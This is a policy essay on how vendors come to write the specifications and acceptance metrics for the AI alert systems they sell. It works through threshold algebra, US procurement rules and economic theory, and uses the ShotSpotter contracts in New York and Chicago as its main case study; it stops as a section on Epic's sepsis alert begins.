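# Letting vendors write the safety specification for AI they sell

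## What a specification fixes, and how vendors come to write it

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do. Organisations use one for most complicated purchases, from bridges to payroll software. The seller builds to it, and both sides consult it when they disagree about whether the seller has delivered. It matters more than usual for an AI system, which will make errors at some rate however good it is. Someone has to write down which errors count, how many are tolerable and who should catch them.

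The vendor, the company that sells the system, often writes the specification that the buyer will later use to judge the vendor. (Vendors are called contractors in defence procurement and providers in EU law on AI.) The buyer is the organisation that pays for the system and answers for its use, such as a police department, a hospital or a ministry. The question throughout is how far a vendor's specification captures what the buyer cares about.

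### The four parts

Suppose a city buys software that listens to its water mains through sensors and alerts a repair crew when it detects a possible burst pipe. The specification has to settle four things.

A specification needs a measure, the quantity by which the parties judge performance. This could be the share of real bursts that the software detects or the share of alerts that turn out to be real bursts, and the same software can do well on the first and badly on the second. A burst that the software fails to report is a miss (false negative), and an alert with no burst behind it is a false alarm (false positive).

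The specification needs two kinds of threshold. The software gives each suspicious sound a probability and raises an alert when the probability passes a set value, the alert threshold. The acceptance threshold is the score the software must reach, such as detecting 90% of bursts, before the city takes it over or pays for it.

The specification also fixes the test, including which sounds are used, which pipes they come from, and who decides afterwards whether a pipe had really burst. The system will score differently on recordings from the vendor's demonstration site, where the pipes are new and the street is quiet, than over a winter on the city's own iron mains. When the result decides whether the buyer takes over the system, the parties call it an acceptance test.

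The last part is the oversight design, which sets out how people check, correct or stop the system and what records this leaves. It covers, for example, whether a dispatcher listens to each sound before sending a crew. Oversight decisions can also limit what tests can find. If dispatchers can cancel alerts and nobody logs the cancellations, the city cannot work out later how many false alarms the software raised.

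### How a threshold encodes values

Of the four parts, the alert threshold looks the most technical, and it is the one where a value judgement is easiest to see in numbers. Let a miss cost the city M and a false alarm cost it F. For the burst pipe, M is the flooded street and the lost water, and F is a crew digging up a sound road. Suppose the probability that a given sound is a real burst is p. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Alerting is the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

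p > F / (F + M).

Charles Elkan set out a general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001); the short form assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If the city considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm (M = 9F), the right alert threshold is F/10F, or 0.10. If it considers a miss only three times as bad (M = 3F), the threshold is 0.25. Engineers cannot determine which threshold is right through technical skill, because the choice depends entirely on how bad the city considers a flooded street compared with a wasted dig.

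Conversely, under this rule a threshold of p implies that M/F equals (1 − p)/p, so anyone who leaves the software set to 0.5 has in effect decided that a burst main is no worse than an unnecessary hole.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the sensors pick up 1,000 suspicious sounds in a year. The software assigns a probability of 0.02 to 500 of them, 0.15 to 300 and 0.60 to 200. If these estimates are right on average, 175 of the sounds are real bursts.

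| Alert threshold | Alerts | Bursts missed | False alarms | Cost to the city if M = 9F | Cost to the city if M = 3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (alert on everything) | 1,000 | 0 | 825 | 825F | 825F |
| 0.10 | 500 | 10 | 335 | 425F | 365F |
| 0.25 | 200 | 55 | 80 | 575F | 245F |
| 1 (never alert) | 0 | 175 | 0 | 1,575F | 525F |

Each valuation has its own best row, as the formula predicts. Suppose the contract fines the vendor for every missed burst and for nothing else. The vendor's own F is then zero, so its best threshold is also zero, and the software alerts on everything. It scores 100% on the contract's measure. For a city with M = 3F, however, it costs 825F a year in wasted digs, compared with 525F for having no system.

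A real vendor would stop short of zero, because a customer whose crews dig 825 pointless holes does not renew its contract. But the vendor still has an incentive to move toward zero, and how far it goes depends on what the customer notices.

The same algebra shows when a buyer can safely let the vendor set the threshold. If the vendor pays a fine of m for each miss and f for each false alarm, its best threshold is f/(f + m). This equals the city's own threshold whenever f and m are in the same ratio as F and M. The fines can be far smaller than the damage, as long as the ratio is right and someone counts both kinds of error.

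The formula needs accurate probabilities. If software reports 0.60 for sounds that are bursts only one time in five, it will mislead at any threshold. F may not stay fixed either, because crews who have dug too many empty holes start to respond slowly, so each false alarm also makes the next real burst more expensive.

### How bidders come to propose their own terms

In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases by federal agencies, gives vendors a way to write these terms. It is called performance-based acquisition, and it means that the agency buys a result and leaves the method to the seller. The terminology took its present form about twenty years ago. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Change to Performance-based Acquisition* (2006) records the final rule that added definitions of the two main documents.

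Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 37.6*, which covers services, an agency may write a full performance work statement itself or issue a shorter statement of objectives. The statement of objectives must contain at least the purpose, the scope or mission, the period and place of performance, the background, the required results and any operating constraints. Bidders respond with their own work statements and may also propose the performance standards. The agency must then evaluate whether those standards meet its needs. It may also require bidders to submit a draft quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how the government will check the work, though the final plan remains the government's.

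Under the regulation, the statement of objectives does not become part of the contract. The binding text is the vendor's work statement, which began as the winning bid. An official who listed "no more than one false alarm a week" among the operating constraints therefore has to make sure that the work statement includes that limit, or it will not be binding.

The subpart also tells agencies to describe required results rather than how the contractor is to achieve them. This is sensible for cleaning an office, but with an alert system it tends to make agencies overlook the alert threshold, since a setting inside the software looks like a "how". Overlooking it does no harm if the performance standards penalize misses and false alarms in the city's own ratio, for the reason given above, but it does if they cover only one of the two.

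The procedure is changing in small ways. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began to rewrite all of it, first by posting model text that agencies could adopt ahead of formal amendment. The model text for Part 37, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, moves performance-based acquisition to subpart 37.1 and keeps the bidder's right to propose both the work statement and the standards. When a bidder has proposed the standards, the agency must now identify the methods for assessing performance against them and write both the standards and the methods into the contract. The new subpart no longer mentions draft surveillance plans. On paper, these changes give the buyer somewhat more control over how performance is assessed, while the bidder can still propose the standards. Part 37 has since entered formal rulemaking, as the law firm Wiley reported in *FAR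 Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

For AI in particular, the government recommends the performance-based route. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (memorandum M-25-22, April 2025) covers most federal agencies' AI purchases outside intelligence and national security systems. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, and under it agencies are "strongly encouraged" to use performance-based techniques. OMB argues that outcome-based requirements let an agency assess a vendor's claims before award and monitor performance afterwards, while a traditional statement of work may contain needless restrictions that shut good products out. It recommends surveillance plans partly because agencies find it hard to define relevant metrics before they have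 seen any bids, and a plan open to negotiation lets them do so later. Agencies are also most likely to adopt a vendor's suggestion when they have trouble defining the metrics themselves.

OMB says that before tying payment to performance, agencies "must carefully consider" whether the metrics correspond to the outcomes they want and can capture baseline performance. It also says government staff should expect to take a more active part in monitoring.

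The firmest instructions concern testing. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble as closely as possible what the system will encounter in use, and the vendor should have no access to them. A developer who has seen the test data can tune the system to them, by design or by accident, and the score is then a poor measure of how the system will perform on new cases.

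Agencies may instead let vendors do the testing "when most appropriate", provided the agencies watch closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Contracts must also set out the vendor's testing procedures and may not stop an agency from disclosing the results internally. OMB does not require contracts to let agencies publish the results.

So M-25-22 protects the test fairly well and warns about the measure, but it offers no guidance on who should set an alert threshold. For oversight, it relies mainly on a companion memorandum, M-25-21, whose minimum risk practices apply to "high-impact" uses. These are broadly uses where the output is a principal basis for decisions that affect rights, safety or access to services.

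### Rules against writing the rules of one's own competition

US procurement law has long recognised that a firm that drafts the requirements may write them to suit itself. Lawyers call this problem "biased ground rules". It is one of three kinds of organisational conflict of interest, in which a contractor's other interests could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. The phrase "biased ground rules" does not appear in the relevant part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, by the law firm Steptoe, traces it to *Aetna*, a 1995 bid-protest decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress.

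The rule behind the phrase is section 9.505-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Preparing specifications or work statements*. A contractor that prepares complete specifications for an existing type of product, for use in a competition, may not supply that product for a reasonable period, which must be at least as long as the first production contract. A contractor that prepares or helps to prepare a work statement for a competitive purchase may not supply the resulting system or services. The stated aim is to get the government unbiased advice and avoid suspicion of favouritism. Under the rule, agencies "should normally prepare their own work statements".

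Both bans have wide exceptions. The ban on specification writers does not cover a firm that supplies specifications or data about its own product at the government's request, or one that helps with drafting as an industry representative under government supervision. The ban on writers of work statements does not apply if the firm is the sole source, if it took part in the development and design work, or if more than one contractor helped write the statement. The regulation exempts developers because agencies normally choose the firms with the most advanced work in the field, and these firms will design around what they already know and can often start production sooner and with more understanding. It therefore treats their advantage as "an unavoidable one that is not considered unfair".

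An AI company could easily fit within these exceptions if it sells a system that it developed with the agency or that nobody else can supply. Even without the exceptions, the rule does not cover a bidder that writes a work statement in response to a statement of objectives. The rule applies to a firm that shapes the terms on which others must compete. This bidder imposes nothing on its rivals, because the regulation provides for each of them to write a work statement as part of its own offer. A definition that the FAR Council proposed in January 2025 supports this reading. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, the definition described biased ground rules as arising from what a firm does "as part of its performance of" government work, meaning before the competition and in another role.

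The rewrite of the regulation has so far left the rule where it was. The January 2025 proposal, in the Federal Register (2025), would have moved all the conflict rules from subpart 9.5, on contractor qualifications, to a new subpart 3.12. The overhaul that began later that year did not make that move. According to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a law firm's guide to the changes, the FAR Council intends to issue a policy on the subject later. The model text for Part 9, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, keeps section 9.505-2 under its old number and almost word for word. It also still lets an agency head or a senior delegate waive the rule in writing when applying it would not serve the government's interest.

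Wiley noted in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the model texts. The formal proposals of 18 September 2026 included Part 9, and comments on them closed on 19 October. The proposals gave no date for final rules, so the section's permanent place is still undecided.

EU law is less strict. Article 41 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the general directive on public procurement, allows a firm to bid even if it has advised the public buyer or helped to prepare the purchase. The buyer must take appropriate measures to keep competition undistorted, including giving the other bidders the relevant information it exchanged with the firm and enough time to prepare their bids. It may exclude the firm only if nothing else would secure equal treatment, and only after giving the firm a chance to show that its involvement could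 not distort competition.

Both systems deal mainly with the choice between bidders. The US rule also aims for unbiased advice, but only from a firm acting as an adviser. A vendor can comply fully with either system, win fairly and still work to a specification that ignores false alarms.

### The case for letting vendors write

Procurement officials have good reasons beyond convenience to let vendors write the specification. The developer usually knows more than anyone else about which sounds cause errors in its system, how quickly the system deteriorates when pipes or sensors change, and what level of performance is achievable at what price. A city engineer who writes a specification without that knowledge may demand 99% detection, which no product can deliver without thousands of false alarms, or may prescribe a type of sensor that the industry abandoned years ago. The regulation's argument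 for exempting developers relies on the same kind of expertise.

Speed matters too. When the White House (2025) announced M-25-22, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". If a requirement takes two years to draft, the product it describes may have gone through several generations by the time it is finished.

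The regulation's official rationale is that measurable standards and financial incentives, in a competitive setting, will encourage bidders to find innovative and cost-effective ways of doing the work. If one bidder proposes to find 80% of bursts and another offers 90% for the same price, the buyer learns something it could not have written down in advance.

This last argument is the strongest, but it depends on bids the buyer can compare. In the table, the software finds 94% of bursts at a threshold of 0.10, and 33% of its alerts are real. At 0.25, it finds 69% of bursts, and 60% of its alerts are real. Two resellers of the same software could truthfully offer "94% of bursts detected" and "60% of alerts confirmed", and a buyer without its own measure would think they were different products. Competition over standards works much better once the buyer has fixed the measure and lets bidders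 compete on the score. It works worst where the vendor suggested buying the system, as GAO has found with some federal AI purchases.

### Why the vendor's text may drift from the buyer's values

Economists have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind. They argue that any contract of some complexity is incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee, describe and prove in court everything that matters. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, applies this to public services. In its model, a private contractor can work to cut costs, and some of the cuts damage quality in ways the contract does not cover. The contractor keeps the savings and bears none of the damage, so it cuts too far. The paper's main application is private prisons. The pipe vendor could similarly stop retraining the software as the mains age,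 or send fewer people to check whether its alerts were right, without breaching any term.

A second difficulty arises when the buyer cannot judge quality even after the purchase. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence qualities, with repair services as a leading example, since the customer relies on the mechanic both to say what the car needs and to supply it. Alert systems have this problem for one kind of error but not the other. The city learns of a false alarm when the crew digs and finds no leak, but it may never learn of a slow leak under a car park that the system missed. In other settings false alarms are harder to detect, because whoever responds finds nothing and cannot tell whether there was ever anything to find. In either case the buyer has to take the rate of the unseen error on trust, often from the vendor's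 own records.

Even an honest vendor with a good measure will neglect what the measure leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An agent divides its effort between two tasks, and the principal can measure results on only one. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a stronger reward for the measured task means the agent gives up more by working on the other, so it shifts effort to the measured one. In their best-known illustration, teachers paid by test scores spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear expression.

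Holmström and Milgrom show that when the unmeasured task is essential and the agent would do some of it for a flat fee, the best contract may contain no performance pay. Tying more pay to a partial measure makes things worse. This result is rather unwelcome to advocates of performance-based buying. OMB's caution about contract incentives is consistent with it, although OMB's advice generally favors metrics and payments linked to them.

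All three mechanisms operate even when a city drafts every line itself. It will still leave gaps, struggle to observe misses and reward the wrong thing. But a vendor that writes the specification can also select measures, tests and acceptance scores that favor its product. Many options would look reasonable to an outsider, and the vendor knows which ones its product does well on, while the buyer typically does not. The vendor can propose those without saying anything false. It may not even notice that it is choosing, because the measures it knows best are the ones its engineers have spent years improving. The gap is therefore likely to be widest where the buyer has least expertise, and to shrink where the buyer fixes the measure, counts both kinds of error and keeps its own test data.

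In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue from administrative law that a government agency adopting a machine-learning system also adopts choices about goals, values and acceptable risk. These choices often replace judgements that officials used to make case by case. If the agency made them by regulation, it would have to give reasons, build a factual record and in many cases hear from the public. When it makes them by buying a system, they rest on little expertise beyond the vendor's, and people outside the agency may not know that there was a choice. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design decisions as policymaking, with deliberation and public participation, and to favour systems whose built-in assumptions officials can see and contest.

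An agency that held a public consultation on each of a system's hundreds of settings would struggle to buy anything, so the argument is more persuasive if it applies only to settings that trade one group's interests against another's. The alert threshold is a clear example, because the people whose street floods after a miss are different from the people delayed in traffic by a needless dig, and neither group signed the contract.

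Their argument also complicates the idea of a gap between the vendor's text and the buyer's values, which assumes the buyer had already worked out its values. A city that has never discussed whether a burst is worth three wasted digs or nine has no figure of its own to compare with the vendor's default. It will probably adopt the default, and may come to regard it as a fact about the software.

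## ShotSpotter: an accuracy score that ignores false alarms

ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire in city streets and alerts the police, is a close real counterpart to the burst-pipe software. Its vendor, SoundThinking, was called ShotSpotter, Inc. until 2023 and has more than 170 police departments as customers. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) signed its first contract in 2014 and had paid $45.4 million by June 2023. The contract defines an accuracy score and ties money to it. In June 2024 the city's Comptroller, its elected chief financial officer, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which explains how the score works and what it leaves out.

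### From a loud noise to a police alert

New York has more than 2,000 ShotSpotter acoustic sensors, covering about 90 square miles. When sensors pick up a sharp sound, software locates it and classifies it as probable gunfire or something else, such as fireworks. The software dismisses some sounds itself and sends others to the vendor's Incident Review Center, where an employee listens to the recording, checks the waveform and the number of sensors that responded, and confirms or changes the classification. This is designed to take less than 60 seconds. In June 2023, alerts reached the NYPD an average of 43 seconds after the sound.

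Most sounds go no further, so the police never learn of them. If the reviewer decides that a sound was gunfire, the NYPD receives an alert with the location, the number of shots and any sign of several shooters or automatic weapons. Officers in the precinct get the alert on their phones and go to the scene.

The vendor's own staff review the alerts, so the vendor in effect controls two alert thresholds, one in the software and one in the reviewer's judgement. The NYPD also does not know exactly where the sensors are, because the company withholds their locations as a privacy safeguard, following a review it requested from New York University's Policing Project.

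### What the contract counts

The NYPD's 2021 contract renewal included a service level agreement, which sets a performance level and a penalty for missing it. The system must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the coverage area and locate it within 25 metres of the true position. Shots through a silencer and rounds of .25 calibre or smaller do not count. If the score for any borough falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the vendor owes a credit worth two weeks' fees for that borough.

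The parties calculate the score like this:

score = published incidents / (published incidents + missed incidents + false negatives)

Published incidents are the alerts the vendor sent to the police. Missed incidents are confirmed shootings the sensors did not detect, and false negatives are shootings the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. For the police, both are misses. The vendor supplies the number of alerts, and the NYPD reports the misses when it learns of a shooting from a 911 call or a patrol. The formula has no separate term for an alert that gives the wrong location.

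In January 2022 the vendor sent 102 alerts for Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two more. Its score was 102/(102 + 18 + 2), or 84%, which is below the target. The target didn't take effect until that March, so no credit was at stake yet. If the vendor had also sent 100 alerts for firecrackers and slammed doors, the misses would have stayed at 20 and the score would have risen to 202/222, or 91%. The vendor would have passed without detecting any more gunshots, and officers would have made 100 wasted trips.

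It would have needed only 78 of those false alarms to reach 90%. The score reaches 90% when there are nine alerts for every known miss, so nine extra alerts of any kind make up for one missed shooting.

Let T be the alerts with real gunfire behind them, A the false alarms, K the misses that the police know of and U the misses that nobody reports. The contract score is (T + A)/(T + A + K), while the share of gunfire that the system detects is T/(T + K + U). False alarms and unreported misses both push the score above the true detection rate. The formula also counts an alert in the vendor's favour without any confirmation, but counts a miss against the vendor only after the police have confirmed a shooting.

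The credits have been small. SoundThinking (2024) listed them in an open letter to the Comptroller, along with each borough's monthly scores. Two weeks of Manhattan's fees come to $23,173. From the second quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2024, the company paid $90,756 in total, roughly half a percent of its New York subscription fees for that period. In July 2022 four of the five boroughs scored below 90%, but the company owed a credit only for Manhattan, because no other borough had a second such month that quarter. The auditors wrote that every zone outside Manhattan met its 2022 targets, but the company's own figures show a credit for Staten Island, which scored 89% in April and 86% in June.

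Brad Lander, the Comptroller at the time, thought the contract's scoring rule gave the vendor a significant incentive to send more doubtful alerts. The credit alone seems too small to create such an incentive, but a missed shooting also embarrasses the company with its customer, and the contract gives it no reason to hold back a doubtful alert.

The figures fit Lander's suspicion but don't confirm it. Manhattan's score was between 78% and 93% in 2022 and rose to between 93% and 97% in the first half of 2023. The share of alerts citywide that police could confirm as shootings fell, from 20% and 17% in two sampled months of 2022 to between 8% and 13%. Looser reviewing would produce this pattern. But the company says it also moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, where noise and dense buildings had hidden gunfire. The two periods also cover different seasons. Nobody has published a test that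 separates these explanations.

### What the auditors counted instead

The auditors checked how often an alert led to a confirmed shooting. They began with July 2022, which had the lowest contract score of that fiscal year, and September 2022, then the latest month available. When the confirmation rates were low, they added January to June 2023. The auditors did not choose these months at random, and they warned against projecting the results onto other months.

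They relied on the NYPD's own tracking report. An alert counts as confirmed there if officers find a gun, shell casings or video, if there is a victim, an eyewitness or an arrest, or if someone called 911 to report a shooting. By that standard, between 8% and 20% of alerts in the eight months were confirmed shootings. For June 2023 the auditors went into more detail:

| Outcome of the first investigation | Alerts | Share | Average time per alert | Total time |
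|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not given | not given |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411.2 hours |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 15.7 hours |

Officers spent 426.9 hours in one month on alerts they could not confirm, equal to about 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer answered each alert and 72 if two did. The NYPD does not track this time, so the auditors estimated it by matching two databases by hand. They counted from the first unit's arrival until a dispatcher logged the outcome, but the NYPD pointed out that officers may leave earlier or later than that. It also noted that officers already on patrol answer the alerts without overtime, though this still takes time from their other work.

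The NYPD's main argument for the system is speed. Public data for September 2022 suggested that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes sooner than they reached emergencies reported to 911, but those emergencies included robberies, burglaries and assaults. When the auditors looked only at 911 calls about shots fired outdoors, in June 2023, the gap was 1 minute 38 seconds. Response times were 3 minutes 50 seconds for alerts and 5 minutes 28 seconds for calls. The NYPD objected that the time for calls is measured from when the caller dials, and people may hesitate for minutes after hearing a bang. The objection is fair, since an alert goes out within a minute whether or not anyone calls, but nobody knows how long callers wait.

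The best evidence for the system is in an appendix to the audit. Of the 122 confirmed shootings that ShotSpotter reported in June 2023, 33 had no matching 911 call. Without the system, the police might have learned of those shootings late or not at all.

### Who wrote the standard

The auditors describe the standard's origin in two ways. In one passage they refer to performance standards "set by NYPD", and in another to a formula "agreed upon by NYPD and ShotSpotter".

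SoundThinking wrote in its letter that other cities customarily assess accuracy over the whole coverage area at once, while New York assesses it borough by borough. The company also called the 90% requirement stricter than any other customer's. This suggests that its contracts regularly include some kind of accuracy guarantee and that New York obtained a tougher version. SoundThinking also produces the monthly scorecard, and the auditors found that the scorecard's terms mean essentially the same thing as the contract's, though the wording differs. Most likely, the vendor proposed the measure and the NYPD bargained over how strictly to apply it. Neither the audit nor the letter shows who proposed the formula or whether anyone suggested counting false alarms.

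Scoring by borough helped the buyer because a citywide average would have hidden failures in Manhattan, which has only about 7 of the 90 square miles covered. The auditors found that Manhattan scored below 90% in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022.

The NYPD had a much weaker answer on false alarms. When the auditors recommended a more meaningful accuracy standard, the department replied that it was open to suggestions but had "not received a recommended standard". It had been buying the service for almost ten years by then. It had a view of the system's value to officers and victims but had not developed its own way to measure that value.

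### The case for the vendor and the police

Ralph Clark, SoundThinking's chief executive, argued in the letter that the auditors had measured the wrong thing, because the absence of evidence of a shooting "isn't evidence of absence". A revolver does not eject its casings. A gunman firing from a car may leave them inside it, and other shooters pick theirs up because police can trace them. Wounded people leave, witnesses refuse to talk, and cameras may point the other way or belong to a shop that is closed for the night. The NYPD made several of the same points and added that most alerts lead to a complaint report and then to follow-up by detectives, whose later findings do not appear in the tracking report.

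The company also published five recordings from 2023 that it considers obvious gunfire, although police had confirmed none of them. The recordings show that the confirmation rate understates the number of real shootings, but not by how much, because the company selected them.

The vendor and the police are right that nobody knows how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts had gunfire behind them. The false alarm rate in June 2023 was 5% if all of them did and 87% if none did. Lander used the top of that range when he said in February 2025 that the system sends police to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". Confirmed alerts can also be false alarms, since a 911 call from a neighbour who mistakes a firework for a shot counts as confirmation.

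But if the company defends its alerts by pointing to unreported gunfire, it must also allow for unreported gunfire when it counts misses, which would lower its score. According to a 2018 Police Commissioner's report that the company cites, 75% to 80% of shots-fired incidents in New York never reach 911. If shootings that the sensors miss go unreported at the same rate, the police learn of only a fifth to a quarter of them, and Manhattan's 20 known misses in January 2022 would represent 80 to 100. Even if all 102 alerts were real, the system would have detected only a little over half of the gunfire, compared with an official score of 84%. The true figure may be higher, because police are more likely to hear about a missed shooting if someone was hit.

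The police have another argument, which does not depend on how many alerts are real. They may care far more about a missed shooting than about a wasted trip. SoundThinking quotes a federal estimate that a person with serious trauma can bleed to death in three to five minutes, and lists victims in several cities whom police found after an alert. Under the threshold formula, an alert that is real 13% of the time is worth sending if a miss is at least 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure rises to 11.5 at the 8% confirmation rate, the lowest in the audit. A police chief could reasonably accept either ratio, even while treating every unconfirmed alert as false.

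Police would have heard about many of the shootings anyway, which makes the sum less favourable. If the benefit lies mainly in the 33 shootings without a 911 call, the NYPD answered about 25 unconfirmed alerts for each one, and for the other 89 shootings it gained only some time. A false alarm may also do more harm than taking up half an hour of police time. Critics worry about over-policing in minority neighbourhoods, where officers arrive expecting an armed person and find people who have done nothing.

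Neither side's position justifies the formula in the contract. A department that considers a missed shooting 50 times as bad as a wasted trip would still lower the score for each false alarm, perhaps by a fiftieth as much as for a miss. The New York formula raises the score for each false alarm.

### The data that would decide it

The dispute depends on what share of unconfirmed alerts were gunfire and how many shootings produced no alert. Neither number is known, but better records could reduce the uncertainty about both.

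The vendor already has most of what is needed to evaluate the alerts. Independent listeners could judge a random sample of recordings, including sounds that the reviewers dismissed, without knowing which ones had led to an alert. Some recordings would remain ambiguous, but the results would be far more informative than five chosen examples. The NYPD could add the final outcome of each case once detectives finish with it. It does not collect this now, so nobody can check its claim that later investigation raises the confirmation rate.

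To estimate how often ShotSpotter misses gunshots that nobody reports, a city can instead fire blank or live rounds at known places and times, mix in firecrackers, and see which sounds produce alerts. The reviewers should not know that a test is under way, or they may listen more carefully than usual. The test would also check the 25-metre promise.

To determine the alerts' value, the city would have to match them to 911 calls about the same shooting and record how soon officers arrived and whether they found someone who needed help. SoundThinking correctly objected that the auditors had compared alerts with calls about different incidents. The city could start with the 89 confirmed shootings in June 2023 that had both an alert and a call.

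### What New York did with the audit

The NYPD accepted two of the auditors' five recommendations, agreeing to keep pressing the vendor wherever it scores below 90% and to pay the vendor's invoices on time. It took no clear position on developing a better accuracy standard or on publishing the data, warning that people unfamiliar with shooting figures might misinterpret them. It rejected the advice to evaluate the system more thoroughly before renewing the contract in December 2024, saying there was no time and that losing the system could endanger the public. The auditors replied that almost six months remained.

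On 5 February 2025 Lander declined to register the renewal on procedural grounds (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). The old contract allowed three more years, but the new document added an option for a fourth, which the city's procurement rules do not permit. The NYPD had also signed without the legal approvals required for changed terms. The Comptroller can consider only procedure when deciding whether to register a contract, so the audit played no part in the decision.

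Lander complained that the contract gave the vendor no incentive to reduce false alarms, and hoped that the new police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, would reconsider it. The department could fix the procedural faults without changing the formula. It is unclear whether New York has since agreed to terms that count false alarms.

Other cities have also hesitated to renew. In June 2026 Detroit's council voted 5–4 to keep the system for $2.1 million, despite privacy objections (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). In September the council in Springfield, Illinois, withdrew a three-year, $1.1 million contract while the mayor sought changes to it (Gardner Lara, *ShotSpotter stalls*, 2026).

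### Chicago's search for a replacement

Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against ShotSpotter, ended Chicago's use of it in September 2024, saying the city had spent $100 million on "walkie-talkies on a stick". Chicago had used the system since 2017, only on the South and West Sides, where most of the city's shootings happen. Johnson objected to the concentration of surveillance and aggressive policing in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and promised that any replacement would cover the whole city.

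In February 2025 the city began looking for a new system, and nine companies, including SoundThinking, submitted proposals. That November the head of the city's Office of Public Safety Administration told the council that her team had reviewed the proposals and sent a recommendation to the chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts (Hecke, 2026, *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*). Almost a year later Roberts was still weighing the bids and would not discuss them because the negotiations were confidential.

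On 20 October 2026, just before a hearing on the delay, Roberts announced a pilot in six police districts. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) quotes Roberts's letter, which said the trial would let the city "independently evaluate vendors’ claims" and assess performance under real conditions before making a long-term investment. New York never gathered this kind of evidence. In the letter, Roberts promised a focus on "effectiveness, reliability and privacy protections" but did not say how the city would recognise a false alarm or find gunfire the system missed.

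The plan changed within three weeks. Aldermen saw it as a delaying tactic, and one complained that the city had not consulted the police department. All six districts had previously had ShotSpotter, although the mayor had promised citywide coverage. On 10 November, Roberts told a council committee that the city had halted the one-company pilot and would test products from several firms instead (WTTW News, *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System*, 2026), but she gave no firm date.

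The new plan could produce better evidence if the firms' sensors cover the same streets. Each system would then detect some gunfire that the others missed, including shootings that nobody reported to 911. If the city gives each firm its own district, it will not easily be able to compare their alert counts, because the districts differ in noise, buildings and gunfire.

In a non-binding referendum on 3 November, nearly 72% of voters said the city should restart gunshot detection. The ballot described a technology that "informs first responders when gunshots are detected". Much like New York's formula, that wording mentions only correct alerts. A poll that WTTW commissioned from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, covered false alarms as well as benefits. Of 1,108 adults surveyed in September, 69% thought a system would probably speed up the police response, and 59%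 thought it would probably send officers to incidents without gunfire.

Black and Latino residents, and residents of the South, West and Southwest Sides, were more supportive and less worried. These are largely the people who would be affected by both missed shootings and false alarms, and their answers are some evidence for the NYPD's view that misses matter more. The poll did not measure how many false alarms they would accept for each shooting detected.

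Both camps in Chicago also cite what happened after the sensors were no longer in use. Johnson notes that homicides reached a 60-year low in 2025. An analysis by the sociologist Rob Vargas found that they fell by about 29% across the city and by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that had lost the system. So removing it did not bring a visible surge in killings, though these figures can't be used to estimate how many people a working system might have saved.

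Hecke, whose outlet is critical of the mayor, counted 98 shootings since the shutdown in which victims in areas ShotSpotter used to cover seem to have waited a long time for help. In these cases 61% of the victims died, compared with about 21% of everyone shot in Chicago in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the effect of delay, because someone shot in the leg can usually call for help and so will rarely end up on such a list. Even so, in some of these cases nobody called 911, which is when an alert would be most useful.

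On 18 November the council voted to give Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay to aldermen (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). The vote was 43–7 (Focal News, *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot*, 2026). By 3 December the city had neither awarded a contract nor started the pilot, and more than half of the council wanted the old ShotSpotter equipment back in the meantime. City officials say that buying a system this complex usually takes two to three years. The deadline is 18 December, which leaves little time to try several systems before the city has to choose one or explain the delay.

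## Epic's sepsis alert: accuracy as the vendor and as hospitals measured it

A hospital can check an alert system more thoroughly than a police department can. If ShotSpotter misses a gunshot that nobody reports, the city never learns of it. When an alert misses a patient's illness, the patient is usually still in the hospital, where staff keep recording vital signs, test results and treatments. Researchers have used such records to test a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. They measured much lower accuracy than Epic had, largely because they defined sepsis cases and timely predictions differently.

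### The disease and the software

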